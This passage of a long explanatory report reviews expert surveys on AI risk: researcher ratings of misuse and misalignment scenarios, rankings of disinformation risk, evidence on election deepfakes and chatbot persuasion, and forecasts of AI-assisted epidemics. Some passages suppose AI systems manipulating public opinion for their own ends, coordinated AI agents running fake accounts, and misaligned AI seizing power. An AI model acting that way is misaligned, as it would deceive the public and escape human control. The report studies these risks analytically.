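| 10 | AI systems with the wrong goals become very powerful and humans decide less | over 30% |
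| 11 | Near-full automation makes it hard for people to find meaning in their lives | over 30% |

Grace and colleagues give exact combined shares for six scenarios and show the other five only in a chart. They report that every scenario passed 30% and that six of the eleven passed 50%. Five of the six exact shares are above 50%, so exactly one of the other five scenarios must be too.

False information and opinion manipulation rank first and second both by the combined share of "substantial" and "extreme" answers and by "extreme" answers alone. The main change is in the scenario about dangerous groups, which ties for third on the combined share but drops to fifth on "extreme" answers alone. It ranks below inequality on that measure even though slightly fewer people gave inequality one of the top two grades, so more of the concern about dangerous groups must have been "substantial".

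These differences are small, and with 1,345 respondents, chance could easily move each share by about two percentage points in either direction. The seven-point gap between false information and opinion manipulation is too large to explain by chance, but another sample of the same size might have ranked inequality equal to or above dangerous groups.

### What the concern was about

Engineered viruses drew fewer "extreme" answers than inequality did, even though they could kill more people than anything else near the top of the list. Respondents may have thought such an attack unlikely, but Grace and colleagues acknowledge that it is impossible to tell from the ratings whether respondents considered a scenario likely, disastrous or both.

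This affects some scenarios more than others. AI already made it easy to produce false information in 2023, so researchers rating that scenario were mainly judging how much damage the falsehoods would do. For the engineered virus scenario, they also had to guess how likely it was, because nobody had yet used AI to make and release one.

Grace and colleagues do not report reasons for the ratings, but other answers in the survey may explain why deception ranked so high. The combined forecasts gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could produce a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular musician. About 81% of those who answered a question about AI systems in 2043 thought it likely that some would talk like a human expert on most topics. Someone who expects both has good reason to expect convincing impersonation and propaganda.

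Despite high concern about scenarios such as the spread of false information, respondents were divided on whether AI progress should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 38% chose a faster pace, 35% a slower one and 27% the current speed. Most respondents (68%) also thought that good long-run outcomes from machines that outperform humans were more likely than bad ones.

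Only two of the scenarios clearly describe misuse, in which people do harm on purpose. In one, authoritarian rulers control a population, and in the other, dangerous groups make weapons. Both scored 73%. The false information scenario includes honest mistakes, and "AI systems manipulate large-scale public opinion trends" could describe a government's propaganda campaign, a recommendation system designed only to keep people watching, or an AI system that persuades people for its own ends. Although these two scenarios scored highest, their scores are therefore less useful as measures of concern about misuse than the two scores of 73%.

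The list also has no separate scenario for cyberattacks. Some respondents may have counted hacking software among the "powerful tools" that dangerous groups could make, but that scenario's example was a virus, and the answers don't show how many did. The survey therefore can't show whether AI researchers were more worried about cyberattacks or deepfakes.

### Misuse compared with misalignment

Two of the eleven scenarios concern AI systems with the wrong goals. Ranked by how often respondents answered "extreme," they came seventh and tenth, while all four scenarios that at least partly involve misuse were in the top five. At most one of the two misalignment scenarios worried more than half of the respondents.

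Elsewhere in the survey, Grace and colleagues asked 661 people for the probability that human inability to control future AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 10% and the mean was 19%. A 10% chance of such an outcome would seem to deserve more concern than deepfakes. The blogger Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, called the survey "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

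Timing may be part of the explanation. The scenario question covered thirty years and the question about losing control had no deadline, so respondents could expect the greatest danger after 2053 without contradicting themselves. They also doubted one step in the usual argument for misalignment risk, that capable systems will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Of eleven traits that AI systems might have by 2043, the median respondent considered only "take actions to attain power" less likely than not.

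A deeper reason is that the share of respondents who are worried is a different measure from a probability. Researchers were also deeply divided on loss of control. About half gave it a probability of at least 10%, and the middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points. If the more worried half chose "substantial" or "extreme" and the others did not, a misalignment scenario would score around 50%, roughly what the survey found. So the ratings conflict less with the extinction forecasts than they first seem to. Nearly everyone was at least substantially concerned about false information, whereas misalignment greatly worried some researchers and hardly worried others.

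### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. Its summary of the results, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes advanced AI in its title as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This suggests that researchers' forecasts moved earlier again. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming people at every task had moved 13 years earlier.

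The summary contains no ratings for the eleven scenarios, so it doesn't show whether concern about misuse rose or fell between 2023 and 2024. AI Impacts probably repeated the question. According to the *FAQ* on its methods, published in October 2025, its surveys use almost identical questions every year, apart from additions and minor edits.

A small change between the 2023 and 2024 results would be hard to interpret because the samples may differ. The summary calls the 2024 survey the largest of AI researchers at the time, but the 2023 survey had over a thousand more respondents. AI Impacts also says that tens of thousands of people did not respond in 2024. If that means at least 20,000, the response rate was below 8%, about half the 2023 rate. A change of three or four points in concern about deepfakes could then come from a difference in who replied.

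### Did the questions lead respondents?

Most published criticism of these surveys is about extinction, and so are most of the replies in the FAQ. Some of the arguments also apply to the misuse ratings, though they sometimes lead to a different conclusion.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the 2023 survey and later regretted it. Van Erven told Scientific American that the survey emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism or making clear what the imagined AI could do or when. Van Erven thinks such vague ideas distract people from more ordinary problems that are already urgent. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question.

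AI Impacts adds that it tested the questions by having people think aloud as they answered, and that it uses several wordings on some topics to see how much the answers change. It also says that half of the respondents rated everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before the survey mentioned extinction.

That last reply works well for the misuse figures, because people rated those scenarios before they saw any mention of extinction. The results also lend van Erven some support, since researchers were most concerned about a problem that already existed. However, the complaint about vagueness applies to the scenarios too. "Powerful tools" could mean many things, and the wording doesn't specify how capable the AI is or how many people are harmed.

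The list also has problems that critics of the extinction questions had no reason to raise. Each item describes AI causing or worsening a problem, and respondents had no way to say that AI would help, for example by detecting fakes or speeding up vaccine development. Three of the four answers express some degree of concern. "Substantial" also has no fixed meaning, so two equally concerned respondents may have chosen "substantial" and "a little".

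Respondents gave higher probabilities of extinction when the question specified a mechanism. A randomly chosen group of 1,321 people estimated the probability that AI advances would cause extinction or a similar loss of power, with no mechanism specified. Their median was 5% and their mean 16%. Another group, asked about extinction through human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 19%. These answers are inconsistent, because every catastrophe caused by losing control of AI is also caused by AI, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. With groups of this size, a gap this large between the means would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The gap probably arose because describing a mechanism makes an outcome easier to imagine.

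Several scenarios include a specific example, such as "deepfakes" or "engineered viruses". Grace and colleagues report only one wording of each scenario, so readers can't tell whether "AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools" would still have scored 73% without mentioning engineered viruses. The example could have raised the score, or lowered it if some respondents found a virus less plausible than whatever they would have thought of themselves.

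Another criticism applies only to the extinction figures, because the scenario question did not ask for probabilities. People who are not used to small probabilities may write 5% when they believe the risk is closer to one in a million. AI Impacts replies that someone rounding such a small risk to a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, and that many respondents gave 10% or more, which is hard to explain as an attempt to express a tiny risk.

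### The researchers who did not reply

In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader argued that many AI researchers are not very concerned about AI risk, may not have opened the survey, and would have answered differently from those who responded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, suggests that such surveys may instead attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. The effect on the misuse ratings is unclear, since people who expect AI to become very powerful may be both more hopeful about its benefits and more worried about its abuse.

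AI Impacts relies mainly on four pieces of evidence against a large bias:

- The invitation did not mention risk, so most people could not choose to take part because of their views on it.
- About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, which suggests that the topic did not drive many people away.
- Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median for extinction as the whole group.
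- In 2022, invitations with different logos and affiliations, some of them linked to research on AI risk, got similar response rates.

The evidence about invitations and completion applies equally to misuse, but AI Impacts reports the check on people who had thought little about the subject only for extinction. Grace and colleagues also found that people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. They tested whether people with such traits had different views about when machines will outperform people and how good or bad the results will be. They don't report a test for the scenarios, though people who work at AI companies might well judge misuse differently from academics.

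Simple arithmetic gives a sense of how large the bias would have to be. Respondents were 15% of the people contacted, and 86% of them were concerned about false information. For that to be the view of only half of everyone contacted, the share *x* among non-respondents would have to satisfy:

0.15 × 86% + 0.85 × *x* = 50%

This gives *x* = 44%, so non-respondents would have to be about half as likely as respondents to be concerned. For the scenarios at 73%, *x* is 46%. Differences of that size are possible but would be surprising, because the invitation did not reveal the topic.

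A smaller bias is more plausible. A tiny informal poll cited by AI Impacts suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might stay away because of their opinions, though AI Impacts considers even this unlikely. If all of those people were unconcerned about misuse and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the 86% would fall to 79% and the 73% to 67%. Most researchers would still be concerned about all four misuse scenarios, but a bias of this size could change the order of scenarios only a few points apart if it affected some more than others.

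### Funding and ties

Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the 2023 survey, and critics have objected to AI Impacts' links with effective altruism. They worry that researchers who depend on funders concerned about existential risk might, even unintentionally, design a survey that makes the risk look large.

AI Impacts agrees that it's generally reasonable to ask about funding, but says that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so it has little incentive to please anyone. It also tried to reduce bias by spending much of the survey money on paying respondents, which would have been strange if it wanted a biased result. This account of its motives is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. A stronger safeguard is that Grace and colleagues registered their analysis in advance and released the questions and anonymised answers, so anyone who suspects a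 slanted analysis can redo it.

Publishing the data doesn't correct for a biased choice of questions. But funders worried about extinction would have little reason to want deepfakes at the top of the list and misaligned AI near the bottom, so this criticism is weak for most of the misuse figures. It is slightly stronger for engineered viruses, which people who study existential risk also worry about.

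### Are machine learning researchers experts on social harm?

Few AI researchers specialise in propaganda, repression or terrorism, and Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents may lack expertise in the non-technical factors that shape the future of AI.

In its FAQ, AI Impacts gives two reasons to listen to them anyway. First, people have often claimed that nobody who works in AI worries about existential risk, and the survey disproves that claim whether or not the worried researchers are right. Second, policymakers have to guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is making the decision. AI Impacts still advises readers to treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

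The argument about a mistaken public belief gives much less support to the misuse ratings, because people rarely claim that AI researchers are unconcerned about deepfakes. The argument about well-informed guesses applies only to subjects the respondents know well. They can judge how soon AI will produce a convincing fake video, but whether the video will change an election result depends on voters, and whether a terrorist group can turn an AI system's advice into a working pathogen depends largely on laboratory skills. Lack of expertise therefore seems the most damaging criticism of the misuse figures, and neither a higher response rate nor different funders would fix it.

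Opinion polls from 2023 add to the doubt. Grace and colleagues cite a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which about 80% of American voters considered AI-spread misinformation an important concern, and a YouGov survey in which 85% of people were concerned about misleading deepfakes. The figure for AI researchers was almost the same, at 86%. Their answer may reflect technical knowledge, but it may also reflect the same news everyone else read. In the Harris poll, people who had tried AI were less concerned than those who had not, yet the researchers were about as concerned as the people who had never used it.

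Of the 671 researchers who answered a question about public concerns over future AI risks, 55% said these concerns come largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. The researchers were, however, about as concerned as the public about false information.

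## 2024 to 2026: disinformation and mass opinion manipulation

The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 were most concerned about false information (86%) and the manipulation of public opinion (79%), but most of them do not study propaganda or voters. Two organisations have since put similar questions to other groups. The World Economic Forum surveys leaders and experts from many fields, and the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), a scientific organisation based in Zurich, surveys researchers who study how information spreads.

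### The World Economic Forum's rankings

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk to the world over the next two years. Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, quote the Forum's warning that AI was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies". The risk stayed first in 2025 but fell to second in *The Global Risks Report 2026* (World Economic Forum, 2026), behind geoeconomic confrontation, in which states use tariffs, sanctions and other economic weapons against each other.

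These rankings come from the World Economic Forum's Global Risks Perception Survey. For the 2026 edition, the Forum surveyed its network of people in business, government, universities, international organisations and civil society in August and September 2025. It kept 1,302 of the 1,564 responses, and 1,105 of those kept included a severity rating for at least one risk. Respondents rated the severity of 33 risks from 1 to 7, once for the next two years and once for the next ten. Severity meant the likely effect on populations, the economy or environmental resources worldwide. The Forum ranked the risks by average score.

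| Risk (2026 edition) | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Geoeconomic confrontation | 1 | below 10 |
| Misinformation and disinformation | 2 | 4 |
| Extreme weather events | 4 | 1 |
| Cyber insecurity | 6 | 8 |
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 30 | 5 |

Misinformation fell to second place as geoeconomic confrontation climbed eight places in a year. Respondents may not have become less worried about misinformation, since its score could have risen slightly and still been overtaken.

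AI rises from 30th to 5th between the two horizons, the largest jump of any risk. Respondents may expect the worst effects of AI to arrive after 2028. They may also have counted AI's current harms under other headings, such as deepfakes under misinformation and AI-assisted hacks under cyber risk.

Adverse outcomes of AI ranked 30th by average severity but eighth on another survey question, which asked respondents to choose the one risk most likely to cause a material global crisis in 2026. Geoeconomic confrontation got 18% of the votes, misinformation and disinformation 7%, and adverse outcomes of AI 4%. The two rankings can differ this much if about fifty people are very worried about a risk and most of the others are not, because fifty votes matter when votes are spread over 33 risks but barely change an average of a thousand scores.

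The rankings are good evidence of what an international elite considers urgent, but much weaker evidence about AI misuse. Respondents gave no probabilities, so nobody can score the 2024 ranking against what happened, and the Forum says its report does not offer predictions. The top-ranked category also covers all false content, whether or not it was made with AI or meant to deceive. Because every respondent could rate every risk, the averages mix the views of the few who study propaganda with those of bankers and climate scientists.

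Global averages also hide differences between countries. The World Economic Forum separately asked over 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about the greatest threats to their own country. Misinformation and disinformation made the top ten in 67 countries but came first in only four.

### Specialists in misinformation

The IPIE began its surveys in 2023 by inviting scientists who had published peer-reviewed research on subjects such as deepfakes and algorithmic bias. Each year it has asked whether they expect the information environment (the system through which people get and share information) to improve or worsen.

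| Survey | Researchers | Countries | Expect it to worsen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 289 | 54 | 54% |
| 2024 | 412 | 66 | 63% |
| 2025 | 438 | 76 | 72% |
| 2026 | 470 | 71 | about 75% |

The rise since 2023 is too large to be random sampling error, though the respondents were not the same people each year, and only 17% of those invited in 2025 replied. Some of the pessimism may also come from researchers' own professional situation. In the IPIE's *Trust Under Threat* (2025), 34% said they censored themselves on social media because of career worries, and 23% feared losing their funding.

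Researchers surveyed by the IPIE worry about AI, but they worry more about who controls social media platforms. In *Global Information Environment Faces Escalating Threats, Experts Warn* (2024), 63% thought AI-generated videos, voices, images and text had already done harm, and 67% worried about growing effects over the next five years. Yet respondents considered platform owners the greatest threat, followed by governments and politicians. In the Social Science Research Council's *IPIE Global Expert Survey 2026* (2026), unaccountable platforms were still the biggest concern, although concern about generative AI, especially video, had grown.

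Two smaller surveys asked directly about AI. For *On the same page?* (2026), Weikmann, Wouters and colleagues surveyed 47 academics, 29 fact-checkers and 16 journalists in early 2025, all of whom work against disinformation in Europe. Ninety percent agreed that AI-generated disinformation will cause confusion about what is real, and 69% agreed that it will undermine democratic debate. Most also agreed that the subject is part of a moral panic of the kind common with new technology, and only a third disagreed. Many of these specialists therefore believe both that the danger is real and that people exaggerate it, which a single concern rating would not show.

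Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Experts disagree on how to fight AI disinformation*, surveyed 54 people, of whom 39% were AI researchers or developers and 26% worked on disinformation, fact-checking or the media. Respondents rated the threat from deepfake video at an average of 6.19 on a scale from 1 to 7, audio at 5.91, images at 5.74 and text at 5.57. In a question about the most urgent risks, 78% named election interference by deepfake video, 46% named cyberattacks and 46% named non-consensual deepfake imagery. Respondents could evidently name more than one risk. Only 12% of the people contacted replied, and none of the respondents lived in Africa or Latin America.

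Experts give three main reasons for concern. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, chatbots can argue with each voter individually, and realistic fakes give people an excuse to reject genuine evidence. Some of these concerns could prove justified and others not, since large numbers of fakes might persuade nobody and still make people doubt real footage.

### Cheaper false content in the 2024 elections

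Nearly half of the world's population had the chance to vote in 2023 and 2024, soon after image generators and chatbots became widely available. The IPIE's *The Role of Generative AI Use in 2024 Elections Worldwide* (2025) lists 215 incidents of generative AI use across the 50 countries that held competitive national elections in 2024, with at least one incident in four fifths of them. Candidates and parties were responsible for 25% of the incidents, foreign actors for 20% and other known sources for 9%. The remaining 46% had no known source.

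The database classifies 69% of the incidents as harmful but does not measure how many votes they changed. Its compilers worked from media reports, according to the IPIE's *Global Trend of Widespread Role of GenAI in National Elections in 2024*, so they will have missed fakes that journalists never noticed, and those that journalists did notice were probably the most alarming. Still, 215 reported incidents is only about four per country, far fewer than many people had predicted.

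Kapoor and Narayanan examined 78 cases of AI use collected by the magazine *Wired* and estimated what similar content would have cost to make without AI. Half of the cases were not deceptive. The deceptive content in the other half would have been cheap to make without it.

Users of the social network X can attach notes to misleading posts. GovTech, a news site about technology in government, cites research by Valerie Wirtschafter that found AI-generated media made up only 1% of the posts flagged this way after ChatGPT's launch. Real images taken out of context remained a bigger problem. The true share of AI media may be higher, because users may not recognise some fakes as AI-generated.

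In one of several serious incidents, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. The same article reports that the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, found no significant evidence that AI had altered election results. This finding makes a large effect unlikely but cannot rule out a small one, because many other things influence a result and nobody can rerun an election without the fakes.

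Experiments also give some reason to question the specialists' focus on video. An IPIE analysis combined 60 measured effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *The Persuasive Risks of Generative AI Misinformation and the Evidence on Countermeasures* (2026), participants in more recent studies found AI-written falsehoods more credible, while people had become more sceptical of deepfakes and other false visuals. Loth and colleagues' respondents rated text the least threatening of the four media overall, though they rated it highest for health.

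These are averages, and one convincing video can still do damage. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* opens with a fake war clip on X that fooled an ambassador. Video generators have improved quickly, so older experiments may understate how convincing current deepfakes are.

### Persuasion by chatbots

Unlike a poster or a fake video, a chatbot can respond to each person's objections. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this kind of persuasion in three experiments with 76,977 participants. They had 19 language models argue about 707 political issues and checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

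Further training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a hypothetical model that moved average opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 9 points after a 51% gain. The researchers concluded that using larger models and tailoring messages to the individual probably matter less. An earlier experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts similarly found no statistically significant difference between tailored and untailored messages written by GPT-4. This is some evidence against the common fear that AI will persuade people by exploiting what it knows about each of them.

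The models persuaded people by quickly producing many relevant claims, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This weakens a reassuring suggestion in *Don't Panic Yet*, Felix Simon and Sacha Altay's 2025 essay on AI and elections, that chatbots persuade mainly by giving facts, which would favour whichever side has the evidence. The essay cites an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which a chatbot reduced belief in false conspiracy theories but not in true ones, such as the CIA's MK Ultra programme. Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that a model trained to win arguments can be convincing even when a larger share of its claims are false. They don't show that the false claims persuaded better than true ones would have, because more persuasive models may simply have made more claims and got more of them wrong.

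Much also depends on how long the effect lasts. In the conspiracy experiment, belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. But that chatbot used accurate information to correct false beliefs. The effect of a misleading argument about taxes might fade sooner, particularly if the other side can reply.

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer models. Participants recruited in November 2025 either watched an unrelated video or chatted with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 or Grok 4. The chatbot argued against the participant's view on either a $15 minimum wage or college tuition for illegal immigrants. Some chatbots had only a general instruction to persuade, while others were instructed to use information. This design allows a fair comparison between companies' models, but it provides little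 evidence of lasting influence because the researchers measured opinions immediately after the conversation.

Participants in all these experiments agreed to take part, and most were paid, whereas real voters can ignore the messages. Studies of ordinary campaigning suggest that the effect on real voters could be much smaller. Kalla and Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in US general elections and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. Their own nine experiments, which tested personal contact with voters, also averaged zero. Aggarwal and colleagues showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

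Neither study tested chatbots, which might persuade the voters they reach better than canvassers or advertisements do, but reaching voters is difficult. Simon and Altay cite Chen and colleagues, who found that AI can match human persuaders when people have to listen, but that traditional campaign methods are currently much easier to use on a large scale. Simon and Altay also cite a 2024 survey in which 27% of people trusted generative AI for political news and information, and only 7% used it for that.

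### Doubt about genuine evidence

If any recording could be fake, politicians can dismiss real ones, an advantage researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for example, Donald Trump falsely claimed that Kamala Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd at one of her campaign events.

There is little evidence that AI has damaged trust more widely. In a small German experiment, people who had seen deepfakes found all types of media less credible, even after the researchers told them the content was fake. Another study found limited evidence that politicians can benefit from calling true stories false. Simon and Altay, who discuss both studies, doubt that AI adds much to this tactic, because politicians have always denied embarrassing facts and whether people believe them depends largely on party loyalty and existing trust in the politician.

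Specialists in Weikmann and colleagues' survey disagreed more about whether people will stop believing anything they see than about the other risks. On a scale from 1 to 7, journalists rated this statement 5.81 on average, academics 4.85 and fact-checkers 4.62. The fact-checkers' lower average is mildly reassuring because they examine suspected fakes every day, but the survey included only 29 of them and 16 journalists, too few to read much into the exact gap.

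Polls find widespread distrust of online news and government information, but they don't establish its cause. The World Economic Forum cites a Reuters Institute survey in which 58% of respondents worldwide worried about telling truth from falsehood in online news. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of US adults trust information from government agencies, and that this trust has fallen on a range of major issues since 2024. Many respondents also found it hard to tell what was true. AI may be part of the reason, but Americans' trust in government also depends on who governs and what officials say.

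An analysis of experiments in 40 countries with more than 194,000 participants, which Simon and Altay also cite, offers a better clue. People were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. If that is their usual mistake, teaching them to suspect everything could do more harm than good. The growing scepticism about deepfakes is therefore hard to interpret, because people may have learned to recognise fakes or may now doubt real footage as well. To find out which, researchers need to show people both real and fake footage.

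### Are the fears overblown?

Simon and Altay make the most detailed case that fears about AI-generated election falsehoods are exaggerated. For such falsehoods to influence an election, people must see them and be persuaded by them. AI makes falsehoods easier to produce, but anyone could already lie, slow down a video or give an old photograph a new caption. People's attention is scarce, and AI doesn't create more of it. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise consider distribution the main obstacle for influence campaigns.

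Simon and Altay add that misinformation depends on demand. A small group of people consumes most of it. They seek it out because it fits their beliefs, and they already have more than enough. Everyone else mostly relies on a few familiar news sources. Better-quality misinformation makes little difference to either group, since a blurry phone video shared by the BBC convinces more people than a perfect fake from a stranger.

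Altay also led the IPIE's 2024 survey, in which most researchers expected the information environment to worsen. Someone can be pessimistic about platforms and politicians and still doubt that AI adds much to the problem.

Simon and Altay limit their argument to broadly democratic countries, and concede that AI content might matter more where voters have little other information. They are also confident partly because people still use news organisations that have an incentive to protect their reputations. The IPIE's respondents were most pessimistic about countries outside the rich world, where 75% expected conditions to worsen in 2024, compared with 63% overall.

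One reply is that 2024 was too early a test. Deepfakes were still fairly new in elections then, and the World Economic Forum says they have since proliferated and gained influence. Before the US election, Brookings' *Misunderstood mechanics* similarly argued that society had probably overestimated online misinformation in the past, but that AI could still change the situation.

This reply is a good reason not to predict 2028 from the quiet results of 2024. It is a weaker objection to the argument about attention. If most people never see a fake, making it more realistic will not help it persuade them. The sceptics' case would be much weaker if AI also changed how false or one-sided material reaches people, which it might do in two ways.

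People increasingly bring their own questions to chatbots, so a slanted chatbot could change more votes without becoming more persuasive. The Forum's 2026 report cites figures showing that the share of people who use AI tools to find information rose from 11% in 2024 to 24%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a slanted chatbot changes the vote of 5% of the people who discuss politics with it. If 2% of voters have such conversations, it changes 0.1% of votes. If 40% do, it changes 2%, enough to decide many elections.

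AI agents, programs that can carry out long tasks with little supervision, could also coordinate to manipulate opinion. Each could run an account, befriend other users, join discussions and adjust its arguments when they fail. Thousands of them could make a fringe opinion look popular to readers and to the algorithms that choose what people see. In *The Verification Crisis*, a survey of 21 experts, respondents considered mass-produced text the most significant systemic threat, partly because it could create a "synthetic consensus" of this kind. They rated deepfake video higher only for shock value.

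Such accounts would challenge the sceptics' main argument, because they would supply the apparent demand and some of the distribution along with the content. They might even become familiar sources that people trust. But the fear rests mainly on reasoning about what agents could do, and the fact that 21 experts find it plausible adds only a little evidence. Simon and Altay note that platforms frequently detect and publicise large influence operations. That record is encouraging, though nobody knows how many operations went undetected. Accounts that behave like separate people should also be harder to link than accounts that post the same message.

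A company could slant its own chatbot to influence users without needing fake accounts or advertising. Simon and Altay say they can't rule this out, whether the motive is to please politicians or to serve the company's own politics. They expect that users would notice all but the subtlest attempts, and that a public backlash and legal action would follow. A small, consistent bias would be harder to detect because users see only their own conversations and would need to compare them with many other people's.

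## 2025: forecasts of AI-assisted epidemics

Researchers have no AI-assisted epidemic to study, so they depend much more on judgement to estimate this risk than they do for election deepfakes, which they can count, or chatbots, which they can test on volunteers. The most detailed attempt to collect such judgements is the July 2025 study by Williams and colleagues for the Forecasting Research Institute. They asked how particular advances in AI would change the risk of an epidemic, whereas the 2022 tournament had covered AI and pathogens separately.

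### The panel and the question

According to TIME, which was the first to report on the study, the survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The panel had 46 experts and 22 superforecasters. The experts included faculty from top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, members of the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, people who had attended major workshops on AI and biosecurity, and researchers at think tanks that work on biosecurity. Twenty-seven reported expertise in both biosecurity and hands-on laboratory biology, eleven in biosecurity only, and eight in laboratory biology only. More than three quarters had a doctorate. The institute invited the superforecasters based on their forecasting records.

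People who attend workshops on AI and biosecurity are probably more worried about the subject than most biologists, while laboratory faculty have less reason to be. Including both should reduce selection bias, but with only 46 experts, a slightly different group could have changed the median noticeably.

Participants estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then estimated it for thirteen scenarios in which AI had achieved a particular result in the first quarter of 2026. The gap of almost two years gives people time to misuse the new ability and governments and companies time to respond.

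### Accidents count too

"Human-caused" covers accidents as well as attacks, as in the institute's later survey by Parry and colleagues. Luca Righetti, who worked on the July 2025 study, interprets its results that way. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, he estimates a 0.15% yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker, half the median expert's 0.3% for all human-caused epidemics, and suggests that laboratory accidents explain part of the difference.

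The two estimates describe different events, so accidents do not necessarily make up the other half. Righetti counted any epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, which should make the estimate higher, but considered only individuals and groups of up to five people, which should make it lower because states and larger terrorist organisations might also attack. There is also no agreed accident rate to subtract. Specialists have reached vastly different conclusions about laboratory accidents even when they used similar models, and Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) reports that experts still dispute how large the danger is.

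The increase that experts expected from AI probably measures misuse better than the baseline does, because the baseline includes accidents at established laboratories, which have little to do with whether a chatbot can give an amateur good advice. Still, some of the increase could come from accidents, since an amateur might release a virus by mistake and professional laboratories might do more risky experiments if AI made them easier.

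### The virology test and the fivefold increase

The best-known scenario involves the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about laboratory methods and why experiments go wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, which leave out explicitly hazardous material. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 279 questions, 172 of which require interpreting an image. Human experts averaged 21.1% on the text-only questions.

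Biosecurity specialists care about this kind of knowledge because people usually acquire it through years of practice. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, told TIME that safety experts have long seen troubleshooting as a significant obstacle for terrorist groups. But a high score shows only that an AI system can answer such questions, not that a person with access to it could complete the laboratory work, let alone carry out an attack.

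Williams and colleagues set a demanding threshold, the score of the best of five teams of virologists. The median expert thought the yearly risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched that team. The superforecasters gave similar answers, and some of the other scenarios raised the estimates by about as much.

Small yearly risks add up. If the yearly probability *p* stays constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years is:

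1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

The table applies this formula to the main results, including two forecasts about safeguards.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 | Chance over ten years at the same rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI matches the best team on the virology test | 1.5% | 14.0% |
| AI lets half of non-experts make influenza virus | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with model safeguards and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 3.9% |

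A 3% risk is about one chance in 34, and a 14% risk is about one in seven. However, the experts forecast the risk only for 2028, and it is unlikely to stay constant for a decade. Better AI could raise it, while better vaccines or faster outbreak detection could lower it.

If an epidemic killed 100,000 people, the minimum toll in the forecasts, an annual risk of 0.3% would mean 300 expected deaths a year and a risk of 1.5% would mean 1,500. The true figures would be higher because some epidemics would kill far more people. At 2.5 million deaths, Righetti's central assumption for an epidemic started by a lone attacker, expected deaths would be 7,500 and 37,500 a year.

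The median forecast was slightly lower for an AI system that enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus than for one that did well on the virology test. This is surprising, because enabling non-experts to make a virus would have demonstrated much more than answering questions well. The difference may be noise. Or respondents may have treated each scenario as a general sign that AI had become very capable, and raised their estimates by a similar amount whatever the details. In that case, the fivefold increase reflects how experts would react to rapid progress in AI more than the importance of virology troubleshooting.

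### How far individual forecasts differ

The institute later surveyed a different panel, which had the same baseline median. The middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. If those annual rates stayed constant for ten years, the total chance over the decade would be 0.05% at the low end and almost 10% at the high end.

Righetti's report gives more detail on how uncertain each person was. In March and April 2025, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters reviewed a draft and made their own estimates. Making the estimates was expected to take about five hours. Righetti chose the experts partly because they had published different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters, who had given high-quality answers in its study.

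Each reviewer gave low, central and high estimates, with a 5% chance that the true value was below the low estimate and a 5% chance that it was above the high one. They gave these for the present and for a scenario in which AI helps many more science graduates make a virus and plan an attack. The table shows the medians, with the low and high estimates in brackets.

| Forecaster | Yearly chance of an epidemic from a lone attacker | The same in the AI scenario |
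|---|---|---|
| Righetti | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Six experts | 0.2% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.08% to 4.3%) |
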